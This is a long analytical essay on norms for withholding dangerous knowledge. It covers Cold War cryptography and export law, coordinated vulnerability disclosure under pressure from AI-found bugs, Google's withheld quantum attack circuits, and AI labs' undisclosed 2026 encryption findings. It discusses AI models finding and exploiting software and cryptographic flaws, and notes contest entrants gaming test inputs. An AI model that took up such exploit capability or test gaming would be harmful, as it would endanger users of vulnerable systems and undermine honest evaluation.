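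Gilmore's action fits the unilateralist's curse in one respect, because Xerox's decision to hold back had no effect once one person with a copy disagreed. That does not establish that he made a mistake. He thought that fast, cheap encryption would protect passwords and private mail and make viruses harder to write. He could not face criminal charges, and Xerox chose not to sue. Markoff mentions only one rebuke from a fellow specialist, a short letter in which Merkle disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

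An NSA spokeswoman said at the time that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received. That figure does not account for papers that authors never sent. Inman recalled that the system eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so quickly.

### Export law and the Bernstein case

Export law was the only means of control that did not depend on anyone's cooperation. The rules covered technical data as well as machines, and officials applied them to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might be in the audience. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists this use of the rules among the practices that turned academics against the government.

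Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had devised a way of turning a hash function into a cipher. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1995 he sued with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that Gilmore had helped found. Steele (1995), in *Speech Before the National Research Council Committee to Study National Cryptography Policy*, gave the foundation's argument that courts allow the government to block speech in advance only in very narrow circumstances and under precise standards, and that the licensing rules were too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions.

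The government's best reply was that a program is a working device as well as a text. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. Later that year the judge ruled that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. People could now post freely available encryption code online if they notified the authorities. Bernstein's case therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although the government had been at serious risk of one against it.

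The courts were one of several reasons for the change. Software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, and DES was already widely used outside the United States despite the restrictions. By the late 1990s, the NSA had also come to support looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). One part of the agency had always been responsible for protecting American communications, and it was quietly working to make civilian networks more secure.

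### Openness as the norm

The NSA's underlying problem was that most academic cryptographers saw the hazard differently. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography itself threatened national security, because businesses and government were coming to depend on computers that anyone might tap. The argument suited researchers who wanted to publish, but a 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also warned that vulnerable civilian systems might increasingly endanger the country. Researchers who believed this had no reason to punish a colleague for publishing a stronger cipher, and there is little sign that any did.

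Instead, they honoured people who resisted. When Davida died in January 2026, Patti (2026) credited him with defending the freedom to do research and Hellman with defending the freedom to discuss it, in *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*. In a field that gives such credit, defying a request for secrecy can improve a researcher's reputation.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) nevertheless lists cryptography among the more secretive fields, alongside biosecurity and nuclear security. That description fits government cryptography, where employers can still dismiss or prosecute people who talk. University researchers developed a habit of openness, partly because they learned to distrust ciphers whose designers would not explain them. Merkle's 1989 paper criticized DES on these grounds and called for designers to publish the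 criteria behind their choices.

Events have mostly supported the researchers. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence was smaller. He now worries about the theft of company secrets, and says that today he would ask how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available. Hellman is less comfortable with how he made his decision. He recalls that in the heat of the dispute he stopped asking what was right and thought about the impact he could have. He says it "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons", though he would still do most of it again.

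## Software security: disclosure deadlines and a banned university

Unlike academic cryptographers, who mostly refused to hold back their results, most software security researchers tell a program's maker about a flaw before publishing it, though they wait only a few weeks or months for a fix. They do this even though nobody licenses them or controls their funding, and any of them could post a flaw online the day they find it. Their restraint is the best evidence that a decentralized field can keep a hazard norm, although AI put the norm under severe strain in 2026.

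### From full disclosure to deadlines

Security researchers argued for decades about what to do when they found a software flaw. If they told only the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software), it might ignore them or sue. Supporters of full disclosure therefore wanted to publish all the details immediately, so that users could protect themselves and the vendor would have to act. A movement called antisec, which never won much support, wanted to publish nothing, because few people can devise an attack but almost anyone can reuse a published one.

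The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, announced a compromise in October 2000. It would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not a fix existed, with exceptions for unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller, a security trainer, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". But CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that large organizations struggle to meet even that deadline, and that without an orderly route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

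This compromise developed into what security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, followed a well-known version of it from 2021 to November 2026. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a report went through these steps:

1. The team privately sent the vendor a detailed description of the flaw and a deadline.
2. The vendor had 90 days to release a fix, or seven if attackers were already using the flaw.
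3. If the vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days for users to install the fix and then published the details.
4. If the vendor missed it, the team published anyway, unless the vendor could promise a fix within a further 14 days.

In July 2025 the team also began announcing its reports of flaws within about a week of making them, naming the product but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025).

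Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took more than six months, and some never came. Vendors did much better with deadlines. They fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws from February 2015 to July 2025 within 90 days, and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. Only 60, about 3%, became public without a fix. Google rarely made exceptions, though it kept Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, private for 216 days.

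An unknown researcher would probably wait longer for a fix, since Project Zero says that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. The team's record for 2026 is also a little worse. By 3 November, according to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, vendors had closed 57 of the year's reports, all but three of them within 90 days. Six more had passed the deadline unfixed, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. Project Zero evidently held Google, its employer, to the same deadline but couldn't get it to fix those five in time.

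### Why most researchers wait

In terms of the condition *d* × *S* > *G*, the norm works mainly by keeping *G* small. A researcher gains little by publishing today if they can publish in 90 days and still get the credit. By contrast, Szilard asked Joliot in 1939 to delay publication with no end date. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, describes the arrangement as an exchange. Researchers offer insight and confidentiality, and maintainers owe them prompt replies and credit.

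A researcher enforces the deadline by publishing the flaw, which penalizes the vendor. Unlike most punishers, a researcher who publishes an unfixed flaw on day 90 benefits by gaining a publication, so the field has plenty of people willing to enforce deadlines.

Once users have installed a fix, most of the hazard is gone, and publishing the details helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Flaws in the mathematics of encryption are harder to repair, because many programs may depend on the same method. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, argues that software is easier to fix than biology, and that this explains why the two fields treat dangerous knowledge so differently. Security researchers admire people who break systems, explain exactly how they did it and ignore anyone who tells them they don't need to know. But a pathogen has no vendor to issue a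 fix, a specific remedy can take years, and protecting everyone in the meantime may be extremely expensive. A 90-day deadline could not have produced protection against the viruses described in the H5N1 papers. Kaufman compares biology to an imaginary world that runs on old, insecure software that its developers no longer maintain, where publishing flaws would mostly help attackers.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can also help real attackers. Project Zero argued that its reports typically covered only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a different flaw. That was a good argument as long as building the rest took skill and time.

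The main way around disclosure norms is the market for unreported flaws, where a researcher can sell to someone who wants to use the flaw and will keep the seller's name secret. The buyer wants the flaw to stay unfixed, so nobody tells the vendor, and colleagues have no publication to criticize. With *d* close to zero, even a severe sanction would deter few sellers. Many vendors pay bug bounties for private reports, which makes selling elsewhere less attractive, but they can't match every buyer's offer. Project Zero set deadlines partly because it had growing evidence that attackers were finding or acquiring many of the flaws that researchers reported.

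### The University of Minnesota

In 2021, Linux developers punished an entire university over a different norm. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers and phones worldwide. They wanted to see whether the volunteers and company engineers who review such changes would notice. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they submitted five patches from two accounts under false names. The researchers had not asked for anyone's consent, and they later said that the experiment had put no vulnerabilities into the kernel.

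The researchers revealed what they had done by publicizing their paper. That November other researchers challenged them on Twitter, and on 1 December a group complained to the IEEE security conference handling the paper. A commenter under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that a real attacker would not have written a paper and most likely would not have been caught.

The ban came months later, and partly by mistake. In April 2021 the same group sent more faulty patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable version, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board soon concluded that the new patches appeared to be in good faith. The university's computer science department nevertheless reacted to the ban at once, suspending the research on 21 April and promising to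 investigate how it had been approved, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

The Linux Foundation demanded a full account of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper. The researchers apologized and complied. Meanwhile, 85 developers rechecked 435 changes associated with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Most of the others no longer mattered or already had fixes. The board said that to regain trust, the university should review its patches internally and find an experienced developer to advise its researchers. Until it had such a process, its patches would "continue to find a chilly reception". The board's Kees Cook thanked the researchers for a further apology in May (Cook 2021, *Report on University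 of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*).

The maintainers could do this because, although the community is open and anyone may copy and change the kernel, they alone decide what goes into the official version, which other developers and companies build on. By banning the university as well as the researchers, Kroah-Hartman gave it a reason to supervise its staff, much as NIH's grant conditions do. He also punished people who had done nothing wrong. Another LWN commenter complained that he had acted alone and left other maintainers with much extra work. The advisory board corrected his mistake about the April patches, but only after he had imposed the penalty.

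Refusing contributions would do little to deter someone from publishing a kernel flaw too early, because that person needs nothing from the maintainers unless they also want to contribute code. Even a banned contributor could return under another name. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer, said in the LWN discussion that the National Science Foundation had funded the experiment and that he understood the foundation had received a complaint. A funder could have influenced even researchers who didn't care about Linux.

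### AI and the race to fix flaws

Coordinated disclosure works best when the person reporting a flaw is the only one who knows about it. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online store for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* quotes a staff member who sorts such reports as saying that waves of nearly identical ones arrive within days once someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw. If each of eleven finders had an independent 5% chance of leaking or selling the flaw, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%.

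Linux developers noticed the same thing. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said they had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were now correct, and duplicates arrived daily. That spring, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag private for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch.

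Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in May that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true", since a skilled or lucky user might find something others would miss. The kernel developers adopted a rule close to Torvalds's. Under *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public but must not publish the code that triggers it.

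Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that publicity can itself do harm by bringing a flaw that few people have noticed to a much wider audience. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, relayed another objection in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), that AI searches are slow and expensive, so rediscovery takes effort. The duplicates support Torvalds's view for the kernel, but they are weaker evidence about obscure programs that few people search.

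AI also speeds up attacks after a fix appears. Attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the fix repaired, a job that used to take experts days. Anand did it with an AI model in 30 minutes for React, a popular tool for building websites. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often develop fixes in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build attacks from the clues in these public fixes.

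Project Zero replaced its policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that the 30-day wait after a fix no longer made sense if attackers could understand the fix almost immediately. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, so it no longer had time to negotiate individual cases. Three days later, Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change applies from 2027 (Zorz, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026).

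### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to about 50 organizations responsible for important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it withheld the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. By late May Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organizations, which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

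This was managed access to a tool, and it created a choke point that software security had largely lacked, but it covered only one model. Anthropic acknowledged that publicly available models could already find many flaws, and it expected other companies to match Mythos Preview soon. The restriction could give defenders time to fix their software, but only if they could work quickly enough.

Anthropic's models also searched open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, for flaws. Outside security firms reproduced many of the findings, judged how serious they were and wrote reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sent other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request. It also published a hash of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check the details once they are published. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz,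 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for such flaws, which lets maintainers decide who learns of them first.

Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had found 37,966 candidate flaws and reported 5,087 to 680 projects, but knew of only 629 patches. That number will rise, since patches lag behind reports, but by May some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick.

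A company can meet a 30-day deadline by assigning more engineers, but a volunteer project may have nobody to assign. Stanley's projects had so many private reports that details were leaking by accident, and he considered making some reports public as soon as they arrived so that more people could help fix the flaws. For those flaws, his projects would give up the delay that coordinated disclosure was meant to provide.

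## Quantum attacks on encryption: the circuits Google withheld in 2026

In March 2026, a team at Google announced that it had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far less computing than earlier methods needed. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, much web traffic and many software updates, and nobody could fix the weakness in 90 days, or even in a year. The team published how much computing the attack would need and a proof that its method worked, but kept the method secret. About two months later, a researcher in France published a comparable method.

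### The cost of the attack

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography that people often use to sign messages. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out a private key from the matching public one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could, and researchers have been estimating the required size ever since.

Researchers measure the size of such an attack mainly in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, each built from hundreds of less reliable physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive elementary operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that breaking one Bitcoin key would take at most 1,200 logical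 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A second version of the attack would need more memory but less time, with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

On hardware like Google's, either version would take about 20 minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

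Those figures are for the whole attack, which consists mostly of adding two points on the curve, a step the machine repeats 28 times. Google withheld its circuits for this step, meaning the exact sequences of operations. One circuit uses 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates, and the other uses 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Each repetition also needs about 200,000 gates to look up data, so the attack takes about 81 million gates with the first circuit (28 × 2.9 million), which is within the published limit of 90 million. The whole attack needs only slightly more qubits than a single addition because the machine reuses them.

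### Why Google withheld the circuits

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement in 2025, had published similar ones before and meant to publish this one. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time, and a published circuit could help attackers more than defenders.

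Defenders still needed to know how much computing power an attack would take, because anyone who overestimated it might put off switching to new ciphers. The US standards institute published ciphers designed to resist quantum computers in 2024, but the government does not plan to finish adopting them until 2035. Some property can't be moved to the new ciphers, such as bitcoins whose owners have lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, some of them for this reason.

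The team presented its decision as a form of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers often wait longer to publish flaws that are hard to fix. It consulted the US government first. In their 31 March announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to follow the team's example but gave no date for releasing the circuits. Their request was therefore more like Szilard's in 1939 than Project Zero's policy, which sets a deadline for disclosure.

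### Proving a claim without showing the method

If Google had published only its estimate, readers would have had to trust the company. Cryptocurrency owners had reason to be wary, since a false alarm could damage confidence in a currency. The team therefore also published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

The team wrote a public program that tests a circuit on 9,024 pairs of points and stops if any answer is wrong or the circuit is too large. An ordinary computer can run these tests because the circuits use only operations it can simulate. The program derives the pairs from the circuit itself, which makes it hard for the team to pick easy ones. The team then ran the program on its secret circuit inside software that produces a short proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check this proof to confirm that a circuit of the stated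 size passed, without learning what the circuit is.

The tests are fairly demanding. A circuit that gave a wrong answer once in 1,000 additions would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all 9,024 (0.999^9,024). Shor's method tolerates occasional errors, so a circuit that passes is accurate enough for the attack. The proof covers only a single point addition, and the figures for the whole attack follow from it by standard methods.

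On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original software accepted as genuine. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly added two points with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that one bug in the software hid gates from the program's counter and another allowed shortcuts that would not work on a quantum computer.

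Google had corrected its code two days earlier, and its estimates were unaffected. But for two weeks the proof had been weaker evidence than it appeared, and readers could not inspect the circuits instead. Trail of Bits says it found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program and good instructions for using it.

### Two months

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, published open circuits that need similar computing resources, along with the code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) also gives a formula for the resources the whole attack needs.

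| Circuit | One point addition | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | At most 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates | At most 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 qubits, 2.4 million gates | About 1,208 qubits, 72 million gates |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 qubits, 1.9 million gates | About 1,462 qubits, 58 million gates |

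Google's totals are upper limits. Schrottenloher's formula gives about 81 million and 64 million gates for Google's circuits, so his own circuits use roughly 10% fewer. According to the security consultant Marin Ivezic in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), the secret lasted 63 days.

Other outsiders besides Schrottenloher had the necessary skills. Within days of Google's announcement, five researchers, including Han Luo, posted a memory-saving method for the most resource-intensive part of point addition, along with their code. They must have started before they could have heard of Google's result.

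The work then became a public contest, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 participants, most of them using AI agents, competed to shrink a point-addition circuit. By 26 July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. The contest's task was slightly easier than the one in the real attack, and some entrants made trivial changes to their circuits until they drew favourable test inputs. But a version adapted to the attack, with 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still used fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. By November, an open estimate cited in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) put the whole attack at 25 to 28 million gates, well under half of Google's figure.

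### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney had never expected the secret to last the year. On the day the circuits appeared, he congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly."

One reason was that his team had already published the main idea. Multiplication takes more computation than any other part of point addition, and four months before the announcement the team had published a more efficient way to do it, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read that paper and applied the technique. Google could have avoided this leak only by also withholding research that had nothing to do with breaking codes. A norm that covered every useful component of an attack would cover much of quantum computing, and few researchers would accept it.

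Gidney also thinks the secrecy attracted competitors. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he estimates that wide attention could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by 100. He mentions that people were setting up a public point-addition challenge because of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists also helps competitors, who no longer have to worry that the search is hopeless. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement created an attention hazard and an idea hazard, and the proof made the idea hazard worse by removing any doubt that a solution existed.

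His last objection is that criminals and spies could learn from a proof whom to threaten. This matters little now, but it would matter a great deal once a machine could run the attack.

These are good reasons to doubt that a team can announce a result and keep the method secret for long, but they are weaker evidence that the secrecy hastened the rediscovery. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says the secrecy "backfired", but open publication would also have drawn attention to the estimate and would have given readers the circuits immediately.

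### The case for more secrecy

Before Google's paper appeared, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, compared this kind of work with fission research in a December 2025 blog post, *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*. He recalled that Otto Frisch published on fission in February 1939, but a year later Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent their estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb only through military channels. Aaronson expected that people who estimate the resources needed for quantum attacks would also stop publishing their estimates at some point, to avoid helping adversaries.

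Aaronson has since moved towards openness. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, he writes that the cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him her field had debated publication for decades and favoured it, after a waiting period that is often 90 days. When he heard of Google's proof, he thought of Frisch and Peierls again, and cryptographers he respected again disagreed. He writes in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that they told him that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. He also doubted that the secret would last.

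The comparison with fission is weak in one important respect, because people who learn that their cipher is vulnerable can replace it, whereas readers in 1940 could not have protected themselves against a bomb. The comparison is stronger on timing, because a 90-day wait is far too short for a replacement that takes years, and no wait would protect the dormant bitcoins. Publishing the circuits could help attackers even if anyone able to build a quantum computer could design them too. Aaronson points out that hackers could submit published circuits to quantum computers that companies rent out online.

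Ivezic expects more secrecy, whether or not it is wise. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, written a few weeks after Schrottenloher's paper, he predicts that company lawyers and security officials will blame Google's failure on partial disclosure. If a laboratory publishes nothing, rivals have no result to match or proof to attack. The United States already requires licences for sharing some quantum technology with citizens of certain countries. In December 2026, the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption, according to an Axios report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026).

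Complete secrecy has worked for longer. Ivezic recounts that in 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not find it until the late 1980s. Britain's signals intelligence agency kept its 1973 version of RSA secret until 1997, long after the MIT team published theirs. Both employers controlled the people who knew, and far fewer outsiders were looking for such results than in 2026.

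Ivezic thinks the case for openness is stronger, since organizations everywhere use published estimates to decide how quickly to replace their encryption. If laboratories stop publishing, outsiders cannot tell one that found nothing from one that is hiding a breakthrough, and fraudsters can say that their breakthroughs are classified. He has heard rumours, which he cannot confirm, that companies are already withholding results.

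### One team's restraint

Schrottenloher violated no norm, because the field had not agreed on one. Google had proposed one, but he had not accepted it. He wrote that a full discussion of Google's reasons was beyond the scope of his paper, and he followed the earlier practice of making results reproducible. He faced no sanction, and the designer of the circuits he had matched publicly praised him.

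Google's side did not treat openness as an offence either. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, an author of the Google paper, also co-wrote the paper on the contest, and Gidney and another Google author reviewed drafts of it. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the startup WarpSpeed did use the zero-knowledge method to certify its own circuit, but good circuits were already public by then.

When several groups have the same skills, one group's silence does little to prevent publication. Suppose five groups could each find such a circuit, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If one group commits to silence, the chance falls only to 94%. It falls to 50% only if four of the five commit.

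Google's restraint delayed the open circuits by about two months, when no machine could have run them, so it is hard to see whom the delay protected. The same delay might be valuable if a suitable quantum computer were about to start work and defenders were nearly ready. But Google could not have extended it, because researchers can design circuits using published papers and an ordinary computer, and nobody can deny them either. Quantum computers are much scarcer, so a company that rents them out could refuse to run an attack even if every circuit were public, though a government with its own machine could run the attack without a company's permission.

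## Encryption weaknesses found by AI: what two labs withheld in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption already in use, with the help of AI models that nobody else had. They told the US government and, like Google that year, kept their methods secret.

These withheld weaknesses are easy to confuse with two sets of results that Anthropic published in full the same year.

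| Date in 2026 | Event | Findings concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes attacks on HAWK and on a weakened form of AES | Published |
| 16 November | Anthropic privately shows several cryptographers its results on lattices | Published two weeks later |
| Late November | Rumours spread that AI has broken encryption, and a review group launches its website | Unclear at the time |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers, and the review group assesses them | Published |
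| 2 December | The NSA calls for faster replacement of older encryption | Withheld |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Withheld |

### The July papers

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it among several candidates that might resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

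The second attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it worked only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling and was still far too slow to use.

Anthropic's decision was easy because neither attack endangered anyone. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and companies, and then published both papers. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, according to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

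In the same announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately. It thought universities, government and industry should work out the answer together, and planned a workshop. If later press reports have the dates right, the question became a practical one within about three months of the announcement.

### The lattice papers and the review group

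The four papers of 30 November are about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems involving regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a quantum attack on these standards and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

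The attack is theoretical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls its scale "galactic", because breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The attack matters because it shows that if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Someone may also improve the attack.

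The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 members, all cryptographers, from universities, research institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It advises on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and make systems easier to repair. Several members had two weeks with Anthropic's results before publication and used AI models to help estimate the cost of the attack, so readers could see an expert assessment on the day the papers appeared. The review went smoothly, but Anthropic wanted to publish and the group did not ask it to withhold anything.

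Rumours also had time to spread during those two weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA, but others were already falsely claiming that someone had broken RSA.

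The review group accidentally added to the speculation. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and a "forthcoming" statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Weis then had to explain that the group was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out the irony that people took a sign of careful coordination as evidence of catastrophe. Unlike them, Flerov was right when he drew a similar inference from the missing fission papers in 1942.

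### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster replacement.

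At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA referred to several companies and had left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled the matter by disclosing that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and were unrelated to the lattice papers or NIST's new standards.

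Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which systems are affected, but outsiders soon had a good idea from the NSA's guidance. It told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and suggested that a larger version of RSA might do as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought. He also concluded that the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the NSA had mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

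Other reports pointed to elliptic-curve cryptography. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers may call a curve broken even if the attack is too slow to carry out. On 7 December the *New York Times* also named elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which rates the story as a rumour because its sources are unnamed.

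The NSA could not tell defenders what to replace without also telling attackers where to look, the same problem raised by Hellman's request for a list of topics to avoid. If Valsorda is right, a rival laboratory now knows that a weakness exists, roughly where it is, and that an AI model can find it.

### Who decided what

The two companies chose to report the weaknesses to the government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

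Some outsiders received briefings. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had received one but could not share all the details. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. His remark is the closest the public has to an independent check.

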